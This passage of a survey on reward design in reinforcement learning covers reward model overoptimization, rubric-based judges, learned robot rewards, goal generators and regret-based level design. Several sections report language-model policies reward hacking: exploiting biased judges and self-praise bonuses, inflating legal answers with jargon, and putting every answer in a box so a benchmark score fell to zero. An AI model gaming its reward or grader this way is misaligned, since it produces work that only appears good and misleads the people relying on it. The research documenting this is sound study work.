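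Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for divergence from the initial policy. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve quality at any given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

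Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any increase in the score would then be real, so selecting more strongly for high scores would bring smaller gains than expected but never a loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the danger of systematic error depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount, for example, still ranks them correctly and does no harm.

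Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that describes how performance rises and then falls in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of N random answers is then better than average by roughly s√(2 log N). A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so it cannot support more than picking the best of those. Keeping the divergence below K imposes a second limit, and together they give

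gain ≤ s√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra data therefore helps very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to train, because K should grow in line with the logarithm of M. Beyond that, further optimisation mostly exploits errors.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gain achieved grew as the square root of log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth in proportion to log M itself fitted almost as well in several settings, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead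 of training a policy.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek avoided reward models for part of its training, and instead used simple rules to compute rewards when it trained the model's reasoning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. With these rules alone, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

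DeepSeek's researchers rejected two kinds of reward model for this work. An *outcome reward model* scores a finished answer, while a *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. Step-by-step scores provide a dense reward and could show where a solution went wrong, but each score is another learned judgement that the policy can exploit, and an answer key cannot be used to check unfinished reasoning. The researchers had seen policies exploit both kinds of model during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to fix the faults would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training process.

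The researchers still used reward models for general questions, which have no answer key. An earlier DeepSeek model judged helpfulness by comparing each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

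*DeepSeek-R1* shows why reward models spread even though their faults were well known. DeepSeek avoided reward models where it had a usable alternative, but a team that drops its reward model for helpfulness has no reward left to train on. Shaping is easier to drop because it speeds up learning on a task that already has a reward, and a team can still train on that reward, perhaps with more computation. Text also suits reward models, because a person or another model can judge an answer without a simulator or a robot.

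### Rubrics and model judges

Many developers now have a language model judge answers during training. A *generative reward model* writes out its verdict, often with reasons, instead of only producing a number. The judge may also use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and third, its reward is 0.7. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric rewards as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers, such as giving medical advice.

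A rubric makes the grading criteria explicit, but the policy can still learn to score higher without giving better answers. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of questions with both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would not make the two scores move in opposite directions.

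As a remedy, they hid a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut earned reward every time. Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Both improved scores were still below the peaks of ordinary training, 67.5% and 31.2%, so a developer who can regularly check results with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping ordinary training near its peak.

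Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge to give a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or the model's praise of its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that favoured self-praise.

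The damage can be much larger. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions while its training reward rose. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

Several groups are working on fixes. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to scores that seem unreliable, which narrowed the gap between the training judge and an independent judge from 0.29 to 0.23. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in machine-written rubrics and repairs them before training starts.

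### Choosing a reward for each question

Training one model on mathematics, translation and conversation requires several kinds of reward. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose among them. For each question, GPT-5 checks whether a collection of reward tools contains a suitable one. If not, it either writes a program, for example to run code on test cases, or searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model and writes the code to use it. *RLAR* adds each new tool to the collection after it passes automatic checks.

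Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat, and averaged the results over nine benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best of four fixed reward models | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Chosen by hand for each kind of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
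| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The reported improvements of 10% and 62% compare RLAR with the models before training. Its lead over GPT-5 as a judge was less than two points for both models. More than a third of Qwen3's gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its score rose from 32% to 94%. The hand-chosen rewards used as a baseline checked mathematics answers exactly, yet training on them lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 60.5% to 42.4%. Something other than the choice of reward probably affected the results.

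RLAR more clearly reduced the computation needed for training. Training with GPT-5 as the judge took about 120 million GPT-5 tokens and 288 hours of GPU time, compared with 24 million tokens and 72 hours for RLAR. Once GPT-5 has written a program to check an answer, the program can run again without calling GPT-5.

The experiment also showed a simple form of reward hacking. Answers to GSM8K questions had to be given after a special marker, while answers to another set of problems had to be given in a box. Three of the fixed reward models did not enforce this difference, and with all three, Qwen3 learned to put every answer in a box and its GSM8K score fell to zero.

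In a separate test, Feng and colleagues had a language model choose one of 50 existing reward models for each of 400 comparisons. The chosen model identified the best answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 93.5% if every choice had been perfect. The language model relied partly on the reward models' published descriptions, which can be outdated or misleading.

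### Learned rewards for robots

Robot tasks often have a success signal, so a learned reward mainly has to make learning faster. Researchers have trained such rewards on videos of people and on robot demonstrations, and have used vision-language models to estimate progress from camera images. But *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) reports that many recent robot-learning projects use only the sparse reward for success.

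Their own method learns a dense reward from successes and failures alone. The agent receives

R + λ × clip(log(w⁺/w⁻))

where R is the success reward. The quantities w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies with which the current state and action occurred, at the same step, in successful and failed episodes. If a movement occurred in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1, so the agent earns a bonus. With the frequencies reversed, it pays a penalty of the same size. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight.

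A robot with a camera almost never sees the same state twice, so it cannot count frequencies. Tsao and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. If the classifier gives a step a probability f of coming from a success, f/(1 − f) estimates the ratio. In the example, f would be 0.75, which again gives 3.

The added reward is not a difference of potentials, so it needs its own proof that it preserves the original goal. Tsao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new reward also maximises success if actions have predictable results and the agent can count frequencies exactly. Under these conditions, any step that has led to success can do so again. Steps that never appeared in a success earn the lowest bonus, so the agent gains nothing by leaving a successful route. The proof does not apply when results depend on chance,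 because a past success may have been luck.

The method nevertheless worked on a real robot arm. Starting from a policy trained on more than 60,000 recorded robot movements, the arm learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. Its success rate, measured over 20 attempts at a time, rose above 80% on all three tasks. With the success reward alone, it did not improve at the first two tasks.

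In simulation, the learned reward also beat progress estimates from a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the learned reward, π₀, a general robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, reached 90% success on four tasks in about half as many steps as with the success reward alone. Before this training, it already succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The classifier learns from successes, so it cannot help a robot that always fails unless someone supplies demonstrations. On the real arm, a person also had to tell the system when an attempt had succeeded.

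## Generator networks that propose goals

A robot that never succeeds at its task can start with easier goals and keep the same sparse reward. If the robot has to reach any point in a maze, it may sometimes succeed early in training when the goal is one metre away, and later goals can be further away. From 2017, several groups trained a second network, the generator, to choose these goals.

The agent in these methods has a *goal-conditioned* policy, which takes both the state and the goal as input. The reward is usually 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, the expected return for a goal is the probability of reaching it. The agent learns little from goals it always or never reaches, so the generator is trained to propose *goals of intermediate difficulty*, which the agent sometimes reaches.

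### Labelling goals by success rate

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built their method, Goal GAN, on a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks best known for producing realistic images. They counted a goal as intermediate if the agent reached it in 10% to 90% of attempts. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into 200 goals, and the program adds 100 goals from earlier rounds so that the agent does not forget them.
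2. The agent trains on these 300 goals.
3. The program works out the success rate for each goal and labels the goal good if the rate lies between the two thresholds.
4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to give a score of 1 to good goals and −1 to bad goals and to the generator's own proposals.
5. The generator learns to propose goals that the discriminator scores at 0, halfway between.

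Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor and makes four attempts at each of six goals. The numbers here are invented.

| Goal | Successes in round 1 | Successes in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 metres away | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 metres away | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 metres away | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 metres away | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Inside a wall | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

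In round 1, the goals at 2, 3 and 4 metres get the good label. The discriminator's best score for a place is 0 when good goals and proposals are equally common there and it has no bad goals, so the generator learns to spread its proposals between 2 and 4 metres. The program then adds random noise to every proposal, which moves some to 5 metres. By round 2 the agent has improved, and the good goals lie between 3 and 5 metres. The goal inside the wall never gets the good label.

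Florensa and colleagues estimated the success rate for most goals from at most four attempts, so the exact thresholds hardly mattered. With four attempts, the rate can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so any pair of thresholds with the lower below 25% and the upper above 75% gives the same labels. But the labels are noisy, because a goal that the agent reaches only 5% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one success in four attempts.

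An untrained agent would fail at almost every random goal, so the generator starts by learning to produce goals that resemble the positions this agent visits.

The main tests used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight joints, which had to learn to reach any given point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. On average over ten random seeds, agents learned faster with Goal GAN than with any alternative that Florensa and colleagues tried. Agents given random goals did very poorly because most goals were out of reach. When the reward was a penalty for distance from the goal, the ant learned to stand still. In another maze, where the agent was a moving point, average success over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth.

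Only about 20% of the generated goals in the ant maze were of intermediate difficulty at any stage, yet the agent learned almost as fast as one trained only on such goals. The goals for that second agent were found by sampling reachable goals at random and testing each one before use, which took orders of magnitude more experience. Training the generator on every attempted goal, regardless of difficulty, slowed learning, so the generator has to track the agent's ability. It need not use the two success-rate thresholds to do so, because selecting goals on which the agent's success rate was changing fastest worked about as well.

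### Setting a task by doing it

Goal GAN can propose a point inside a wall. *Asymmetric self-play* avoids this by making the proposer carry out the task first. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, named the two policies Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either reach the same final state from the same start or undo what Alice did. Apart from a scaling factor, their rewards are

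Bob: −t_B

Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that was left in the episode. In an episode of 80 steps, Alice earns 60 for a 10-step task that Bob fails, but only 20 for a 30-step task that Bob fails. A task that Bob completes as quickly as Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by finding the quickest task that Bob cannot yet do, much as PowerPlay favours the simplest unsolved task.

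Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that if training reaches a point where neither policy can gain by changing alone, Bob's policy takes the fastest route between any two states. They assume that the world is finite, actions have predictable results, Bob's policy is a table, and episodes can start anywhere. They do not prove that training reaches such a point.

In their experiments, the agent alternated between self-play and a target task. One task was a maze in which the agent had to switch on a light, open a door with a key switch and reach a flag. Alice began by changing nothing and gradually moved on to tasks that involved three objects. The agent learned the target task much faster than without self-play. When Alice acted at random, her tasks never involved more than one object, and the agent learned more slowly.

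On the mountain car task, self-play did about as well as two leading exploration bonuses. On a task where a simulated worm swims towards apples, it earned reward sooner than both bonuses but finished at a level similar to one of them. These comparisons omit the self-play steps because those steps use no reward from the target task. In one version of the swimming experiment, self-play accounted for 75% of all steps. The results therefore show that self-play reduced the number of attempts at the target task, but it may not have reduced total experience.

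In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues on OpenAI's robotics team dropped the target task. They trained two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice rearranged objects on a table with a simulated robot arm, and Bob had to reproduce the arrangement. Alice received a reward of 5 if Bob failed and 1 for any valid goal, and a penalty of 3 for leaving objects outside the permitted area. When Bob failed, he also trained to imitate Alice's actions.

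After training only on Alice's goals, Bob could push, flip, lift and stack one or two blocks in test tasks that the team had designed separately. The team also trained policies directly on those test tasks with hand-designed curricula. None of these learned to lift or stack, although the team had spent considerable time improving the curricula.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of goals, because Bob also learned from Alice's demonstrations. Without imitating them, Bob failed every test task. The other components mattered less. Learning was slower and less stable when Alice set one goal per episode instead of five, and flipping became unstable when Bob also imitated Alice on goals he had already reached.

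With more computation and up to ten objects of varied shapes, one policy learned to set a table and solve simple puzzles, with varying success. It had difficulty with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. The whole experiment took place in simulation because Bob has to start from exactly the same state as Alice, and resetting a physical table that precisely hundreds of thousands of times would be impractical.

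### Possible, suitable and varied goals

At DeepMind, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, gave the generator separate training objectives for three properties of a good set of goals. Their generator, the *setter*, receives random numbers and a requested success rate f between 0 and 1. A third network, the *judge*, predicts how likely the agent, or *solver*, is to reach a given goal. The setter minimises the sum of three losses:

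- The validity loss makes the setter more likely to propose goals that the solver has actually reached, even by accident. This borrows the idea behind Hindsight Experience Replay.
- The feasibility loss is (J − log(f/(1−f)))², where J is the judge's prediction on the same logarithmic scale. If the requested rate is 0.5 and the judge predicts 0.9, the loss is about 4.8.
- The coverage loss favours varied proposals.

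The judge can learn from one attempt per goal because it generalises across similar goals, whereas Goal GAN needs several attempts at the same goal to estimate a success rate.

The experiments used a simulated room in which the solver had to bring a given colour, or two given colours side by side, to the centre of its view. A pair might require carrying a yellow object to a blue one. With single colours, the solver learned well with several subsets of the losses. With pairs, where fewer goals are possible, removing any one loss made the results much worse. In a grid world where the solver combined coloured objects to make new ones, the validity and coverage losses were necessary, while the feasibility loss only made the results more consistent.

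Racanière and colleagues also built a version of Goal GAN that trained the same solver. It matched their method when the goals were positions in the room but did worse when they were colours, because it tended to propose goals that were too easy. They suggest that its discriminator used most of its capacity to separate possible goals from impossible ones, which left little for estimating difficulty. They averaged each result over only three runs.

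The set of possible goals may also change between episodes, for example when the room has new colours. The setter then has to observe the room before proposing a goal. In the grid world, a solver trained with such a setter performed nearly as well as one trained on goals drawn from the true set of possible tasks. With more objects and colours, the setter could not reliably learn which goals were possible.

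### Effort, and the gap between two students

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator, the teacher, to propose goals that a student can reach only with effort. The teacher earns reward when the student reaches the goal but takes more steps than a threshold, which rises as the student improves. The teacher therefore earns nothing for proposing a goal next to the student or one that is impossible to reach. The student can train on the reward for reaching these goals, with or without the task's own reward. Campero and colleagues report that the student solved tasks in randomly generated environments on which other exploration bonuses failed.

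Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, object that someone has to choose AMIGo's time limit and the size of the teacher's rewards. Their alternative, Curriculum Self Play (CuSP), measures difficulty by comparing two students, again called Alice and Bob. Each student has its own generator, and both attempt every goal. If Alice's return on a goal is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3, Alice's generator earns 0.5 and Bob's earns −0.5. Neither generator earns anything for a goal that both students reach equally well or that neither can reach. The difference in returns is an estimate of regret, which is also used to generate whole training levels.

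There are two generators because, with only Alice's, the curriculum could break down if one student moved far ahead of the other. Each generator also receives a bonus for variety and keeps a record of past goals. If Bob forgets how to reach an old goal, the difference in returns grows, and Alice's generator becomes more likely to propose it again.

Du and colleagues tested students on goals outside the range used in training. For example, a two-legged walker trained on goals up to 10 units to the right and was then tested on goals 10 to 20 units away. Across five simulated tasks, with three seeds each, CuSP generally matched or beat Goal GAN, asymmetric self-play and random goals. Its advantage was clearest on the walker task, where only CuSP reached a distant test goal, although the walker got there partly by using its torso. Random goals were a strong baseline on navigation and arm tasks,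 where they covered the training range well.

On a ball-tossing task, a generator rewarded only for the difference in returns ended up proposing goals in the corners of the permitted range. Adding the second generator helped a little, but high success also required the record of past goals and the variety bonus. But on the walker, removing the variety bonus seemed to improve results. Someone using the method on a new task would therefore still have to tune its settings.

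### Faults that recur

Impossible goals are the most basic problem, because a list of coordinates or colours can describe far more goals than an agent can reach. Du and colleagues gave an arm's goals a third coordinate that the arm could not control. Success fell least with CuSP and most with random goals, so a trained generator is most useful when reachable goals are rare. Proposing only states an agent has visited avoids this problem but limits the curriculum to what that agent can find. Early in self-play, Alice can waste many episodes on simple, repetitive tasks.

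Generators also lose variety. When Racanière and colleagues first built Goal GAN with the same type of network as their setter, its proposals collapsed to a narrow set, and the team had to use a simpler network. In tests by Du and colleagues, Alice settled on one corner of an open space when her only reward came from Bob's failures. Bob became good at reaching that corner but generalised poorly to other goals.

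A goal generator learns from the agent's past results, which become outdated as the agent changes. This can have little effect. Florensa and colleagues found that fresh labels after every update helped only slightly. The problem is worse when the generator learns from a long record of results. In a toy problem by Du and colleagues, the best goal moved steadily across a square, and a generator that relied on old scores never caught up with it. Their method re-estimates old scores using the student agents' value networks, but these are inaccurate early in training.

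Most of these methods also assume that someone has chosen a compact description of goals and written a test for success. For the ant, a goal was two coordinates and the test used straight-line distance. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) replaced this test with a network that estimates how many actions separate two states. Agents trained with the learned test did about as well as those trained with the hand-written one.

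But the learned test could become more lenient during training. As the agent found faster routes, more states came within the permitted number of actions, so it could stop further from the goal and still earn the reward. Estimating distances from random actions largely prevented this. Goals that described the ant's full state, which has 41 numbers, were harder, and Venkattaramanujam and colleagues had to restrict them to stable poses to make learning practical.

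Finally, a goal can be suitably difficult but useless. Racanière and colleagues give the example of teaching a self-driving car to do flips. Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem in the maze with the light switch, where the target task always began in the dark. When they changed how often self-play began in the dark, so that Bob practised the wrong use of the switch, most of the benefit of self-play disappeared.

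A designer can counter the drift by showing the setter examples of the goals people want. Racanière and colleagues did this for pairs of 12 bright colours. A solver trained only on those pairs learned nothing, while one trained with the ordinary setter eventually learned them. Adding a loss that pulled the setter's proposals towards the wanted pairs made learning much faster. But the designer has to know the target tasks in advance, which removes part of the reason for generating goals automatically.

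### Doing without a generator network, and later work

Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also tested whether the generator network was necessary. Whenever their agent reached a goal, it took random actions for a fixed number of steps, and the program used some of the states the agent passed through as new goals. The program kept Goal GAN's rule of training on goals of intermediate difficulty. In both ant environments, the agent learned about as well as with Goal GAN. The random steps required extra experience, but every new goal was reachable. On tasks like these, the rule for selecting goals appears to matter more than the network that proposes them.

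Much of the later research on automatic curricula generates whole levels or uses language models to propose problems in words or code. Work on goal generators for control continues on a small scale. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Salt and Gallagher, 2025) uses one network to propose goals and estimate their difficulty, partly to avoid the instability of adversarial training. The network predicts, as a mixture of bell curves, which states the agent is likely to reach later in an episode. The program draws about 1,000 candidate goals from this prediction, ranks them by likelihood, and picks one between a lower and an upper cut-off.

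They tested the method on controlling a motor and on moving a point through two mazes, with 150,000 training steps per run.

| Share of goals reached | Probabilistic curriculum | Random goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motor, best run | 90% | 90% |
| Two-way maze, best three runs | 100%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Maze with 72 goals, best run | 27% | 19% |

On the motor, all three reported runs with the new method reached 90%. In the largest maze, favouring likelier goals lowered the best result to 15%, and adjusting the cut-offs automatically lowered it to 20%, but doing both raised it to 35%.

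Salt and Gallagher selected these runs from a search over settings, and their method had more settings to search than random goals did. With so few runs, luck could explain part of the difference. They did not test Goal GAN, self-play or a setter, so the results do not show whether their method improves on earlier generators. Their tests also used hand-written success conditions and goals described by one or two numbers, much as Goal GAN's tests had seven years earlier.

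## Generating training levels by regret, and the comparison with random levels

A goal generator chooses only where the agent should end up. In a maze, a designer may also want to vary the walls and the starting point, but drawing thousands of mazes by hand takes a long time. In *unsupervised environment design*, a person writes an adjustable environment and software picks its settings. Each choice of settings is a *level*. The simplest method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random throughout training, regardless of what the agent can already do.

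### Paying a level designer by regret

An alternative is to train a second network to design levels and reward it when the agent fails. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) tested such a network on mazes, where it placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. The network earns the highest reward by walling in the goal, but this makes the maze impossible to solve, so the agent learns nothing.

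Their own method, PAIRED, rewards the designer network for *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets. An impossible level has no regret, because even a perfect agent would score zero. Nobody knows the best return for a newly built maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer network builds a level.
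2. The agent in training, called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, each attempt it several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The designer network and the antagonist receive this difference as reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Suppose the designer network can build three levels. The returns are invented.

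| Level | Protagonist's average | Antagonist's best | Designer's reward for failure | Designer's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Maze with a detour | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the designer network for regret instead of the protagonist's failure makes it prefer the maze with the detour to the one with the sealed goal. Once the protagonist has learned the detour and also scores 0.7, the designer network gets no reward for that maze and has to find another. However, the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent could manage the detour, that maze would score 0, like the one with the sealed goal.

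Because of discounting, the antagonist also earns more on mazes with short solutions than on mazes with long ones. Like Alice in asymmetric self-play, the designer network therefore gets the most reward from the easiest mazes that the protagonist cannot yet solve.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, PAIRED produces a *minimax-regret* policy, whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. At equilibrium, the protagonist cannot gain by changing its policy, and the designer network and antagonist cannot gain even by changing theirs together. They also proved that if some policy solves every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy does too, provided that returns fall into separate bands for success and failure and that the gap between the bands is wider than either band. Discounting can break this condition. With γ at 0.99, successes that take between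 10 and 100 steps return between 0.91 and 0.37. That band is 0.54 wide, which is wider than the 0.37 gap between it and a failure's return of 0.

The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that it probably won't, because optimisation has no general guarantee of convergence when both sides of the game use neural networks.

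PAIRED nevertheless did well in the original experiments, which used five random seeds. On a hand-drawn labyrinth that no agent had trained on, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts. Agents trained against a designer network rewarded for their failure succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded. On another hard maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups never did. Training on random levels was good enough for simpler layouts.

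### Selecting random levels

The designer network is itself hard to train, because its own reward is sparse and, like goal generators, it tends to lose variety. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method, PLR, that needs no designer network. The program draws levels at random, scores each by how much the agent seems likely to learn from it, and stores the scores. For each new episode, it either draws a fresh level or replays an old one. It picks old levels with probability

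P = (1 − ρ)P_score + ρP_stale

where P_score favours levels with high scores and P_stale favours levels that the agent has not attempted for a while, whose scores may be out of date. In one common version, P_score is proportional to 1 divided by the level's rank. With three stored levels, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended PAIRED's theory to replay. In Robust PLR, the agent attempts new random levels only so that the program can score them, and it learns only from replayed levels. This guarantees robustness at equilibrium but discards much of the agent's experience.

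*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) added level editing. Its method, ACCEL, makes random changes, such as adding a wall to a maze, to levels that scored well, and keeps the edited levels that also score well. Levels can start simple and become more complex over many edits.

These methods have no antagonist, so they have to estimate regret from the agent's own experience. Most use one of two formulas:

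positive value loss = average over steps of max(Aₜ, 0)

maximum Monte Carlo = average over steps of R_max − Vₜ

Vₜ is the return the agent's value network predicts at step t, and Aₜ measures how much better the episode then went than predicted. R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. Maximum Monte Carlo looks more like regret, using the agent's best attempt in place of a perfect one. Positive value loss is harder to justify, because it is high when the agent does *better* than expected.

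### What the estimates measured

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these formulas find levels that an agent can learn from. They measured a level's *learnability* as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. This can be read as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1−p. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and falls to 0.0475 at a success rate of 95%.

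Their main test environment, JaxNav, simulates wheeled robots that must reach a goal using distance sensors. They ran the best agent trained with PLR on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent on these levels again and compared the levels' scores with their learnability and success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had mastered also scored highly.

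Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause, because the robot's observations cover only its immediate surroundings and don't show how hard the rest of the level is. Suppose, as an extreme illustration, that success gives a reward of 1, rewards are not discounted, and the value network predicts 0.8 at every step of every level.

| Solvable level | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo | Learnability |
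|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solved 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.0475 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Never solved | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Every success returns 0.2 more than predicted, so positive value loss rises with the success rate while true regret falls. Maximum Monte Carlo gives the same score to a level the agent has solved once and a level it always solves.

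The stored levels showed the same fault. Averaged over training, the agents already solved 84% to 97% of attempts at the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored. The mean learnability of those levels was only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.01 for random levels, so the scoring had found levels about as useful as random ones.

### Training on levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a much simpler alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). In JaxNav, the program pauses training after every 50 updates, runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The agent trains on those until the next pause. This resembles training on goals of intermediate difficulty. The selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a mean success rate of 59%.

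The experiments compared SFL with random levels, PLR and ACCEL in four domains: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, the maze environment Minigrid, and XLand-Minigrid, which has three million combinations of rules and goals. They used ten seeds for single-robot JaxNav and Minigrid and five for the other two domains. ACCEL does not apply to XLand-Minigrid because its tasks come from a fixed database.

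Hand-drawn test levels are an arbitrary sample, so Rutherford and colleagues also tested the worst cases. They sampled 10,000 solvable random levels and ran each trained agent ten times on every level. For each agent, they then picked the levels where it did worst and ran it on those again, because some levels would look bad in the first run by chance alone.

With one robot, all methods had similar average success, but SFL did clearly better on the worst levels. In Minigrid, the methods also differed little on the hand-drawn mazes, but SFL did clearly better on the worst cases. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL beat both PLR and random levels. With four robots, the leading regret-based methods did not beat random levels, while SFL beat both, on hand-drawn maps and on 100 random ones.

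SFL runs the agent on thousands of levels without learning from them, which takes extra computing time. In single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates so that it used no more computing time than the other methods. In Minigrid, the extra attempts took almost no time. With four robots, they instead gave SFL as many updates as the other methods, and an SFL run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of graphics card. Part of SFL's lead with four robots may come from this extra computation. Tuning didn't favour SFL, which had 60 tuning runs in JaxNav, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

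Further tests suggest that the score was the main problem. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo. A rule that treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than p(1−p) but still beat the regret-based methods in single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore came from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solved.

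The rule needs tasks that end in success or failure, and a fast simulator that can run thousands of levels at once. It can also favour levels that depend on chance. A level decided by a coin toss keeps the top score forever because its success rate stays at 50%, although the agent has nothing to learn from it. People also still designed the reward. JaxNav's reward includes hand-written shaping terms for moving closer to the goal and keeping away from obstacles, because the task was too difficult without them.

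### Where true regret is available

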